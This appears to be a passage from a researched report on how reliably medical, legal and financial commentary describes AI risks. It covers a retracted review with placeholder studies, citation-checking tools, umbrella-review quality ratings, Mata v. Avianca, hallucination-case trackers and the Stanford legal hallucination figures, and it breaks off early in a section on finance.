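In April 2026 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Small Language Models for Developing Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a systematic review by Khalpey, King and Abraham. It covered models with up to 10 billion parameters that carry out tasks such as patient triage and medical record-keeping. The authors reported finding 1,164 records and including 35 studies. Their table identifies ten of the studies by author and year and lists the other 25 as "Study 11 [Placeholder]" to "Study 35 [Placeholder]".

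The placeholder rows contain detailed results. Study 24 is a trial with 220 mental health outpatients whose depression scores fell by 4.1 points. In Study 32, the calculated savings for a 500-bed hospital are $2.1 million a year. The authors say they found no randomised trials, but the table lists three, all placeholders. All three economic evaluations are placeholders too, although in the abstract the authors recommend small models partly for their cost.

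*Cureus* retracted the review on 9 September, after a reader raised concerns. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), reports that the 25 studies match no identifiable publications and that the authors could not identify them either. Several of the other ten studies differ from the publications cited for them. For example, the table describes one as a survey of 340 clinicians, but the title in the reference list is that of a systematic review.

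The authors confirmed these facts and proposed corrections, but they disagree with the decision to retract the review. The notice doesn't explain how the placeholders got into the article or accuse the authors of intending to deceive, and a correction could also have put the errors on record. However, removing the placeholders would have left ten studies, and the authors classed six of those as reviews and one as a technical report or perspective in their own table, so little primary evidence would have remained to support the conclusions.

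### Automated reference checks

Topaz's team recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review and screen the articles they have already published. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had identified 33 of the references as problematic by hand, including some with wrong identifiers or other errors as well as invented works.

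| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more when fabrication is rare. If 27 of 10,000 references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, an editor using RefChecker would get about 26 correct warnings and more than 5,000 false ones at the error rates from this test. The test was small, and cleaner documents would probably produce fewer false alarms, but Badalova and Mayr conclude that people should check every warning.

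Some fabricated references also pass because they combine parts of real ones. Nine of the 13 that İlter found were of this kind, and two of those carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted. An automated comparison of authors' names flagged only two of the nine. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, gives a published example from thyroid medicine in which a working identifier leads to a completely different article. (Morley's company sells citation checking.)

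Repeated copying makes detection even harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they couldn't link to any real publication but that other papers had already cited. Their method treated a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing its title consistently, so it would have missed a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied.

Search tools that retrieve papers before citing them can prevent many fabrications. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none fabricated. But he points out that a real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. Checking that a reference exists also won't catch a real document about something unreal, such as the invented disease bixonimania. It would also have missed the placeholder rows in the *Cureus* review, because they had no reference numbers.

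### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv now penalises authors as well as screening papers. Tay reports that the year's suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors failed to check text from a language model. Besides hallucinated references, the examples include a chatbot's comments left in the text and placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results. Once the year is over, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept the authors' papers before arXiv will. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced these terms on X and discussed them with *Nature*.

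The ban gives authors a strong reason to check their references, but it can be applied only when someone notices the evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past moderation, in data ending in August 2025. The high standard of proof protects authors from false alarms like those in İlter's first audit, but it also means the ban will rarely apply to a misquotation or an old story retold as fact, because a person could easily have written either without AI.

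It also doesn't cover journals. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

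## Reviews of AI risk in medicine

Yarar and colleagues at Newcastle University wrote the umbrella review that repeated the 40% hallucination rate for discharge summaries. They wanted to map what health professionals and researchers worry about in language models, and published the result in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in May 2026. They also rated the quality of all 42 systematic reviews they included, which makes their work a useful test of how sound the reviews in this field are.

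### Search and selection

The team searched seven databases in February 2025 and again in February 2026 for systematic reviews published since 2017. A record had to contain a word for concern (such as "barrier" or "limitation"), a word for the technology (such as "ChatGPT") and a word for research. The search found 449 records, of which 63 were duplicates. The team rejected 317 of the remaining 386 on their titles and abstracts and another 27 on their full text, mostly because they did not address concerns. The final 42 reviews covered a median of 32 studies, with a range from 5 to 315.

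Not all of these reviews are about language models. Fifteen cover ChatGPT alone, and 12 cover AI more broadly. The team counted the other 15 as covering several language models, but one of those is about AI that finds bone fractures in medical images. That review's figure of 83% for fracture detection appears in the umbrella review's discussion of how well language models perform.

The team sorted the concerns into seven themes. In their table, legal, ethical and safety concerns appear in 41 of the 42 reviews, data quality and reliability in 39, and costs in only seven. In their abstract, however, they rank technical capability first and ethical, legal and societal matters second. This is probably partly because the technical heading combines four themes and the ethical heading only two.

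They also sorted the reviews by the group raising the concerns, such as plastic surgeons (five reviews) or psychiatrists (four). These labels don't come from surveys of the professions. For example, Sallam's 2023 review of ChatGPT in health care education, research and practice is listed under pathologists.

### The quality ratings

AMSTAR-2 is a 16-item checklist for judging how well researchers carried out a systematic review. Seven items are critical because failing any one can undermine the review's conclusions. A review with one critical weakness rates as low quality, and one with two or more rates as critically low. Two of the seven critical items apply only to meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results. Yarar and colleagues found no meta-analysis in the 42 reviews, although two have "meta-analysis" in their titles.

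The umbrella review rated 40 reviews critically low and two low. The table shows how many reviews at least partly met each of the five remaining critical items. The umbrella review's text and its own table of ratings give different numbers for four of these items.

| Critical item | Reviews meeting it, according to the text | Reviews meeting it, according to the table of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol written in advance | 6 | 7 |
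| Comprehensive literature search | 10 | 12 |
| List of excluded studies, with reasons | 1 | 0 |
| Assessment of the risk of bias in each study | 6 | 7 |
| Risk of bias considered when interpreting results | 6 | 6 |

Without a protocol, reviewers can change their methods after seeing the results. If a review doesn't list the studies it excluded, readers can't tell whether any were left out because their findings were inconvenient. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design distorted its results, and a review that doesn't assess it gives a careless test of a chatbot the same weight as a careful one. In the table of ratings, 26 of the 42 reviews failed all five items.

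Few of the reviews included a bias assessment, which is odd because the team had planned to accept only reviews with a recognisable process and had listed risk of bias as one of its steps. If the team had applied that rule strictly, it would have excluded most of the 42 reviews.

Some reviews may have failed items only because they didn't report a step. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) tells raters to answer "no" when a review gives no information about a step, even though it may have been done. The ratings can also be wrong. Garg and colleagues registered a protocol for their 2023 review of ChatGPT in patient care, but the table has a "no" for that item, though the registration may have been too brief to count. Ratings can also be too generous. Raters judge methods largely as authors describe them, so a review with invented studies, like the one in *Cureus* with 25 placeholders,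 could still do well on several items.

### Why agreement between the reviews is hard to interpret

Of the 42 reviews, 39 mention problems with data quality, but their agreement is weaker evidence than 39 independent findings would be. The team included only reviews that reported concerns, so some agreement was certain from the start. The reviews may also rely on the same studies.

Researchers usually measure such overlap with the corrected covered area. Russell, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior Interventions for Community-Living Adults*, give the formula:

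CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

N is the total number of studies in all the reviews, counting repeats, r is the number of different studies, and c is the number of reviews. The numerator is the number of repeats, and the denominator is the number of repeats there would be if every review included every study. If three reviews include 20 studies each, but only 30 different studies between them, the overlap is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50%. Anything above 15% counts as very high overlap.

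Yarar and colleagues could not calculate this figure because many reviews did not identify their studies properly. Some gave a total but did not cite all the studies in it, and three gave no total. As far as the team could tell by inspection, each clearly reported study appeared in only one review.

That would be surprising, because some of the searches were so similar. An earlier umbrella review by Iqbal, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), *Impact of large language model (ChatGPT) in healthcare*, records the search details of 17 reviews, eight of which are also among Yarar's 42. Two of the eight are about ChatGPT in neurosurgery. Roman and colleagues searched PubMed, Embase and Google Scholar up to 30 June 2023 and included 22 publications. Bečulić and colleagues searched PubMed, Embase and Scopus with similar terms up to 12 August and included 13. The two teams searched a very small literature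 six weeks apart, so they probably found some of the same articles.

Unknown overlap matters most for claims about how widespread a concern is, because reviews that draw on the same few articles can't confirm one another. Yarar and colleagues warn that overlap may have inflated their findings. Even reviews with no studies in common may not be independent. Both neurosurgery teams accepted publications of any type, including editorials, and editorial writers may take their lists of risks from earlier editorials.

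### Errors in the umbrella review

Several mistakes seem to date from the February 2026 update. The abstract of the preprint, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Healthcare Research and practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026), covers only the 2025 search, with 381 records and 39 included reviews. The published version has 42 reviews, but three table captions still refer to 39. The text also describes two reviews as 5.1% of the total, which is correct for 39 but not for 42. The published abstract still gives 12 professional groups, while the table of concerns has 13.

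The update also explains most of the differences between the text and the table of ratings. Three reviews are missing from the text's counts of protocols, searches and bias assessments. All three are from 2025, and the update added the same number of reviews.

Other slips are harder to explain. The abstract gives 448 records, but the main text gives 449. The second figure is probably right, because removing 63 duplicates from it leaves 386. The text also reports that "1 (38%)" of the reviews had two people screen every study, but the correct number is 16.

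None of these errors changes the main result, since the table of ratings and the text support the low scores equally well. But anyone quoting a number from this paper has to choose between two versions of that number, and later authors may well copy the wrong one.

The use of GRADE is a more serious problem. GRADE is a scale for how certain a finding is, given all the evidence on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and other evidence at low. Raters then lower the grade for problems such as bias, disagreement between studies or too little data, and raise it for strengths such as a very large effect.

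Yarar and colleagues instead graded each review separately, rating nine low and 33 very low. As a result, several criteria lose their usual meaning. Imprecision normally concerns how much data supports an estimate, but the team used it for whether a review directly addressed the research question. They also credited eight reviews with large effects, although they state in their methods section that no quantitative measures of effect were available. Grading each concern would have been more useful, because readers could have compared the evidence on, for example, leaks of patient data with that on invented references.

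### Descriptions of models from 2021 and 2023

Under the heading of data quality, the umbrella review gives training cutoffs of September 2021 for ChatGPT 3.5 and April 2023 for ChatGPT 4. One of its "latest estimates" is that ChatGPT 4 scored 85% on neurology examination questions, compared with 73.8% for humans. Both models were long out of date by May 2026.

These descriptions come from the included reviews, most of which are themselves old. The table lists seven from 2023, 28 from 2024 and seven from 2025. The second search covered another full year of rapid growth in language model research but added only 68 records and three reviews. The search terms may partly explain this, since the only version of Anthropic's Claude they include is "Claude v1".

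Each stage adds to the delay. Roman and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, so the articles in their review were at least 34 months old when the umbrella review came out, and the tests in those articles were older still. Peer review explains only a small part of this, since the journal accepted the Newcastle team's paper five months after they submitted it in November 2025.

Single reviews can be almost as out of date. *Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT in Healthcare* (Ghasemi, Amiri and Galavi, 2025) was published in September 2025, but its search ended in May 2023 and all 28 of its studies date from 2023. The last search for *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* was in May 2025, but 33 of its 81 studies used BERT or one of its variants. These older language models mostly classify text rather than write it, so their results are of little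 use for estimating how often a chatbot invents facts.

An old study can still identify a kind of failure that later models share. Yarar and colleagues were mapping concerns, and a concern about privacy still applies after a company releases a new model. A study's age matters more for measured rates and for specific limitations, such as having no access to the web. The team acknowledge that the included reviews' search dates limit their findings, but a clinician who reads only the section on data quality could easily assume that the two dates it gives describe current systems.

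### Whether AMSTAR-2 is too strict

The low ratings might be due more to the checklist than to the quality of the reviews. Shea and colleagues designed AMSTAR-2 mainly for reviews of treatments and did not intend it for scoping reviews or reviews of diagnostic tests. A review of concerns about chatbots may have no treatment, control group or patients.

In *AMSTAR 2 is only partially applicable to systematic reviews of non-intervention studies*, Puljak, Bala and colleagues (2023) tested how far the checklist applies to four other types of review. They used 80 reviews, covering diagnostic accuracy, causes of disease, how common diseases are, and prognosis. The researchers agreed unanimously that seven of the 16 items applied to all four types. Two of those seven, a protocol and a list of excluded studies, are critical items.

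All 42 of Yarar's reviews lack the list, and 35 also lack a protocol, so those 35 would be rated critically low on these two items alone. Puljak's sample contained no reviews of concerns or opinions, but a review that collects opinions seems to need a plan as much as one that counts cases of a disease.

The list of exclusions is a demanding requirement, and reviews on other subjects often fail it too. In *Aromatherapy for Labour Pain Management*, an umbrella review, it was among the four items that reviews met least often. But the result hardly depends on this requirement. If the list no longer counted as critical, 37 of the 42 reviews would still be rated critically low. If only the protocol and the literature search counted, 28 would be.

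Another test is to compare the ratings with those in other umbrella reviews. *Integrating Multi-Omics and Medical Imaging in Artificial Intelligence-Based Cancer Research* (Al Marouf, Rokne and Alhajj, 2025) rated reviews of AI systems that combine medical images with molecular data. Russell and colleagues rated reviews of digital programmes that encourage exercise.

| Umbrella review | Subject | Reviews rated | Critically low |
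|---|---|---|---|
| Yarar and colleagues | Concerns about language models | 42 | 40 (95%) |
| Russell and colleagues | Digital exercise programmes | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Al Marouf and colleagues | AI in cancer research | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| Iqbal and colleagues | ChatGPT in health care | 17 | 0 |

Most reviews in this system do badly, and there is only weak evidence that reviews of concerns about language models do somewhat worse than others. The 80% is four reviews out of five, so one different rating would have made it 60% or 100%. The 62% also comes from AI research, so it doesn't measure how reviews on unrelated subjects score.

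Iqbal and colleagues rated five of their 17 reviews moderate and 12 low, while Yarar and colleagues rated all eight reviews that both teams covered critically low (last row of the table). Yarar's raters agreed almost perfectly with each other on the AMSTAR-2 checklist, with an average kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Raters on one team can therefore agree closely and still reach different verdicts from another team using the same checklist. Iqbal's ratings look generous, since their own table records no assessment of bias in 13 of the 17 reviews.

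Differences between raters could account for much of the gap between 62% and 95%, so these percentages don't show that reviews of AI risk are worse than reviews of other subjects. Some reviews do score well on the checklist. *An Overview of Reviews on Telemedicine and Telehealth in Dementia Care* gave a high rating to all four reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict methods, and rated most of the others critically low. The individual checklist items are better evidence than the overall ratings, because an item such as whether a review has a protocol is largely a matter of fact. Most of the reviews of AI risk apparently had no protocol.

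### What the primary studies measured

Even a well-conducted review depends on the studies available, and most of those don't involve real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. Only 23% of the studies they counted used real patient data, and at least a quarter had samples smaller than 30.

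Reviews of single specialties found similar shares of studies using real patient data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 of 187 studies (24%) did so, and another 48 did not make clear where their data came from. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 32% of 31 studies did. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* covers newer work, from 2024 to 2026, on models that developers had adapted for medicine or connected to a document search. Of its 35 studies, 22 were computer benchmarks and only four tested a system prospectively, on new cases as they arose.

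Invented cases are usually tidier than real ones, and models may do better on them. Three studies in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* compared a model's advice with the decisions of a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Agreement reached 95% for fictional patients but no more than 70% for real ones. These are the best results from a few separate studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

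The type of test also affects how models compare with doctors. According to Yarar and colleagues, the reviews broadly agreed that language models performed as well as humans or better. Chen and colleagues found that the models did better in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. The two findings are compatible if many comparisons were close to a draw, but the larger count supports a more cautious conclusion than the reviews do.

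Researchers have also rarely measured some of the most common concerns. Lists of AI risks usually include overconfidence, which a study can test by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Only five of the 187 ophthalmology studies examined this or any other aspect of uncertainty, while 176 measured accuracy. Most of the infectious disease studies asked the model each question only once, so they could not detect whether its answers changed between attempts. Twenty-four of the 31 were not blinded, which may have favoured the new technology.

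The studies closest to practice examine doctors and models working together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined studies of this kind and judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend trials during routine work at several hospitals, with a shared set of outcomes that prioritizes safety and errors. The Dutch test of discharge summaries partly met this standard by using real hospital records and blinded ratings. Such ratings show whether doctors would accept a summary, but finding out whether mistakes in the summary harmed anyone would require following the patients.

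## Commentary on AI risk in law

Many of the AI failures that lawyers write about happened in court, where a judge described them in a public document, so readers can usually check an example against the decision. Doctors seldom have an equivalent, because patients' records are confidential. Legal commentary is weaker on statistics. Its best-known figures come from a few laboratory tests and have lost details as people repeated them, much as the 40% rate for discharge summaries did.

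### How lawyers write and check commentary

Law students edit most American law reviews. They choose the articles, usually without consulting outside experts, and then check whether the source cited in each footnote supports the text. Few medical journals check references so closely. But students may not be able to judge a study's statistics, and a footnote can accurately cite a weak study. The research on quotation errors covered only medicine, so it doesn't show how well the students' checks work.

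Bar associations issue guidance on what their member lawyers must do. *AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions guidance from California, New York and Florida, and counts more than 25 federal judges who had issued orders on AI use by May 2024. Such documents are based mostly on existing duties and don't need a failure rate, because a lawyer has to check citations whether a chatbot invents one in ten or one in a thousand.

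Law firms and individual lawyers also publish notes for clients, partly as advertising, and do so quickly and without outside review. The English barrister Matthew Lee is more candid than most and labels his own posts on AI as marketing.

Anyone can check the cases that these texts cite. The non-profit Free Law Project has software that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener, its free archive. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that this catches invented cases but, like the automated checks on journal references, misses misquotations of real ones. Coverage is also uneven, because federal filings are available in one place but most American cases are in state courts, whose filings are harder to find.

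### Mata v. Avianca

The standard example of an AI failure in law is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out what happened next in numbered findings.

Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the reply using ChatGPT. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. They filed it on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases cited. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

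LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed a statement that Schwartz had drafted, with excerpts from all but one of the decisions. In his findings, Castel discusses *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* at greatest length. It was supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cites other decisions that don't exist. The court's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and its docket number belonged to another case.

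Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it. He had assumed that ChatGPT was getting the case from somewhere. The two lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after the judge threatened sanctions.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up early. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the six fake opinions, according to the court's summary on Justia, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023).

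Short retellings of the case tend to leave this out. Stanford HAI, for example, describes a New York lawyer who "faced sanctions for citing ChatGPT-invented fictional cases", without mentioning the second lawyer, the firm or the weeks of false statements. Lawyers can learn from the shorter version to check citations, but they can also learn from the order to admit a mistake promptly, which may be more useful to someone who has already filed one.

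Fake cases can also spread by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm listed three of the invented decisions among the authorities in their own brief, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

### Databases of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves.

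Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes this as a judgement call.

A few of the earliest entries show how much the cases vary. In Western Australia, a court said only that a man might have had help, perhaps from a program such as ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester relies on a report in a legal newspaper, and it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. In Brazil, a lawyer was fined after sending an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT, which is unusual but is not an invented citation.

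Other trackers are less strict. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a problem with how a tracker run by Axis Intelligence recorded *State v. Smith*, a December 2026 decision in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that passage, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. The tracker recorded her denial accurately but still listed generative AI as the system involved. Anyone who used the tracker's total without reading the decision would count the case as an AI failure.

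### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

A filing has to pass several stages before Charlotin can count it. The expected number of cases is roughly

cases = F × a × h × d × w × c

F is the number of court filings, a is the share prepared with AI, and h is the share of those that still contain invented material when filed. The last three factors are the chances that someone notices, that the judge writes about it, and that Charlotin finds the decision. The database gives only the product. If one in ten filings with invented material ends up in it, there have been about 23,000 such filings, and if half do, fewer than 5,000.

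The same problem affects comparisons between groups and countries. Vaquill AI reports in a company blog post that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 were American. Charlotin says his coverage of American cases is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there. In Lee's collection, 64% of entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. He points out that these shares are not error rates. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

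Changes over time are a little more informative. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Growing use of AI makes his explanation more plausible. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If a is rising while the number of cases is falling, some other factor must be falling. That could be h, but judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

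Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Of the 2,334 cases in the database in late November, 117 were from the fourth quarter, which leaves 2,217 from before October. It had only 2,184 cases in total on 10 October, so he must have added at least 33 older ones after that date, and the third-quarter figure will probably keep rising.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He sells a citation checker, so this view goes against his commercial interest. He may well be right about the invented citations that courts notice. To estimate how many they miss, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs against public records and read the cited decisions. This would still miss bad advice that never reaches a court.

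### The 58%, 69%, 82% and 88% figures

Commentators who want an error rate usually cite research from Stanford. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on a random sample of American federal cases, with 5,000 from each of three levels of court. They asked questions such as who wrote an opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, and which earlier case it cited. The chatbots had to answer without looking anything up, and the researchers compared their answers with existing legal data.

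Dahl and colleagues posted their paper on 2 January 2024 and a revised version on 21 June. The revision added GPT-4, which did better than the other models and lowered the bottom of the range of hallucination rates. Their follow-up study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), tested commercial research tools and gave a different range for the earlier paper's results.

| Range | Source | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Questions |
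|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69–88% | Dahl and colleagues, January 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Facts about random federal cases |
| 58–88% | Dahl and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Facts about random federal cases |
| 58–82% | Magesh and colleagues, June 2024, citing Dahl and colleagues | Not named | Not named | "Legal queries" |
| 17–33% | Magesh and colleagues, June 2024 | Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 202 legal research questions |

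The second study cites the first for its 82% figure, but the figure matches neither version of the first study. All four people who wrote the first study also worked on the second, so an outsider's misreading can't explain the mismatch. The figure may come from a draft written between the two versions, since the manuscript containing it is dated 3 June, before the revised version came out. Stanford HAI repeats the figure without naming the models. A student editor who checked a law review article against the manuscript or the Stanford HAI text would find the 82% correctly quoted.

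Other writers reported the numbers without the test conditions. Legal Dive applied the 69–88% range to models "queried about a legal matter", and Law360's *Researchers Find Legal Errors 'Pervasive' In Top AI Models* applied it to models "answering legal questions". Both phrases suggest questions that a client might ask, but few clients need to know who wrote an obscure appeals court opinion, and the models did much better on famous cases. *Stanford Study Finds High Percentage of Errors Using Large Language Models*, a note from the law firm Foley & Lardner, names all three models but describes the questions only as "specific legal queries".

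Dahl and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a "hallucination", although the word suggests invention. When they asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed, most of the models were right about half the time, as a coin toss would be. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 0% for naming the court that decided a Supreme Court case, which the citation shows, to 96% for naming the author of an appeals court opinion.

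The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Dahl and colleagues asked each question with and without three worked examples first. They report no substantial difference and discuss mainly the results with examples. But their tables allow a rough comparison across the seven kinds of question they asked about more than one level of court. GPT-4's hallucination rate, as a simple average, is 58% with examples and 53% without. Llama 2's is 87% with examples and 75% without. Nearly all of Llama 2's increase comes from one question, whether a given case exists, which it got wrong for practically all of the 15,000 real cases after seeing the examples. The top of the much-quoted range therefore depends heavily on how one model from 2023 responded to its prompt.

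### The 17–33% range for commercial tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate the American legal research market, and both had advertised their AI tools as avoiding hallucinations by retrieving real documents. Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't afterwards pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

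The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Under this definition, a tool can link only to real cases and still hallucinate. Westlaw's tool, for instance, described a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what the Court decided.

Each tool's hallucination rate also depends on how often it answers. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Ask Practical Law AI had a similar hallucination rate, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either refusing or failing to cite support. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions. It also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

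The Westlaw result came later than the others because Thomson Reuters refused the team access three times and granted it only after they released their first results. Early reports therefore lack the higher Westlaw figure. For example, Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* gives a rate of more than 17% for each company's tools.

The hallucination rates of 17–33% and 58–82% come from studies that used different questions and different definitions, so comparing them can't show that retrieval removes more than half of all hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting their own questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, and the commercial tools hallucinated less than GPT-4.

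The figures are also dated. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) stated in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17–33%, "according to a 2025 article". The article appeared in a journal in 2025, but its research team had run the tests in spring 2024, two years before the library's post, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after those tests.

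### Newer tests

More recent research has tested AI on whole pieces of legal work. In a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality of the students' work. Students using the legal tool produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while students using o1-preview produced somewhat more.

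In 2026 the legal AI company Harvey tested how well AI models write legal briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Checking that the cited cases exist would catch none of these errors. Harvey sells AI to law firms, so it has an interest in the results, but it built the test from public court records.

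Neither study repeats the Stanford questions, so their results can't replace the old percentages. Dahl and colleagues published a set of their questions and answers, which anyone could use to test a current model.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Commentary can exaggerate abilities as well as failures. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

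Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score matched data from the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower on average. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, he put it around the 15th percentile of those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded.

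These corrections concern the comparison group and the essay grading. GPT-4 would still have passed on its reported score. The corrections also provide little evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

The claim has since been applied to models without the results to support it. Foley & Lardner's note on the first Stanford study says that "these generative AI programs have supposedly passed bar exams", referring to GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 was not in that version of the study, and OpenAI's own figures put GPT-3.5 near the bottom of test takers. Dahl and colleagues were more careful in January 2024, citing OpenAI's bar exam result as a sign of growing legal skill but leaving out the percentile.

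Even a correct percentile wouldn't show how a model handles legal research. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly and give a false reason. Magesh and colleagues therefore took 20 questions from a bar exam preparation course and graded the tools' full written answers, including the cases they cited.

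## Commentary on AI risk in finance

Commentators on finance have fewer documented failures to draw on than lawyers, who can look up court decisions. Finance commentators often cite four events: the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, the complaints about Apple Card in 2019 and a payment fraud in Hong Kong in 2024. Officials described all four in public, so the stories are easy to check. Only the Hong Kong case clearly involved AI as most commentary now uses the term, meaning a system that learned its behaviour from data.

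| Event | System | Learned from data? | Official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Program that sold futures at a fixed share of trading volume | No | A large automated sale hit a market already under stress |
| Knight Capital | Program that sent orders to exchanges | No | Faulty software and inadequate controls |
| Apple Card | "Statistical model" for credit decisions | Unclear | No unlawful discrimination found, but poor explanations to customers |
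| Hong Kong fraud | Deepfake video | Yes | The fraudsters played a recording, with no live interaction |

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss. Two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

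A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program with a single rule, which ignored price and time:

target sales = 9% of trading volume over the previous minute

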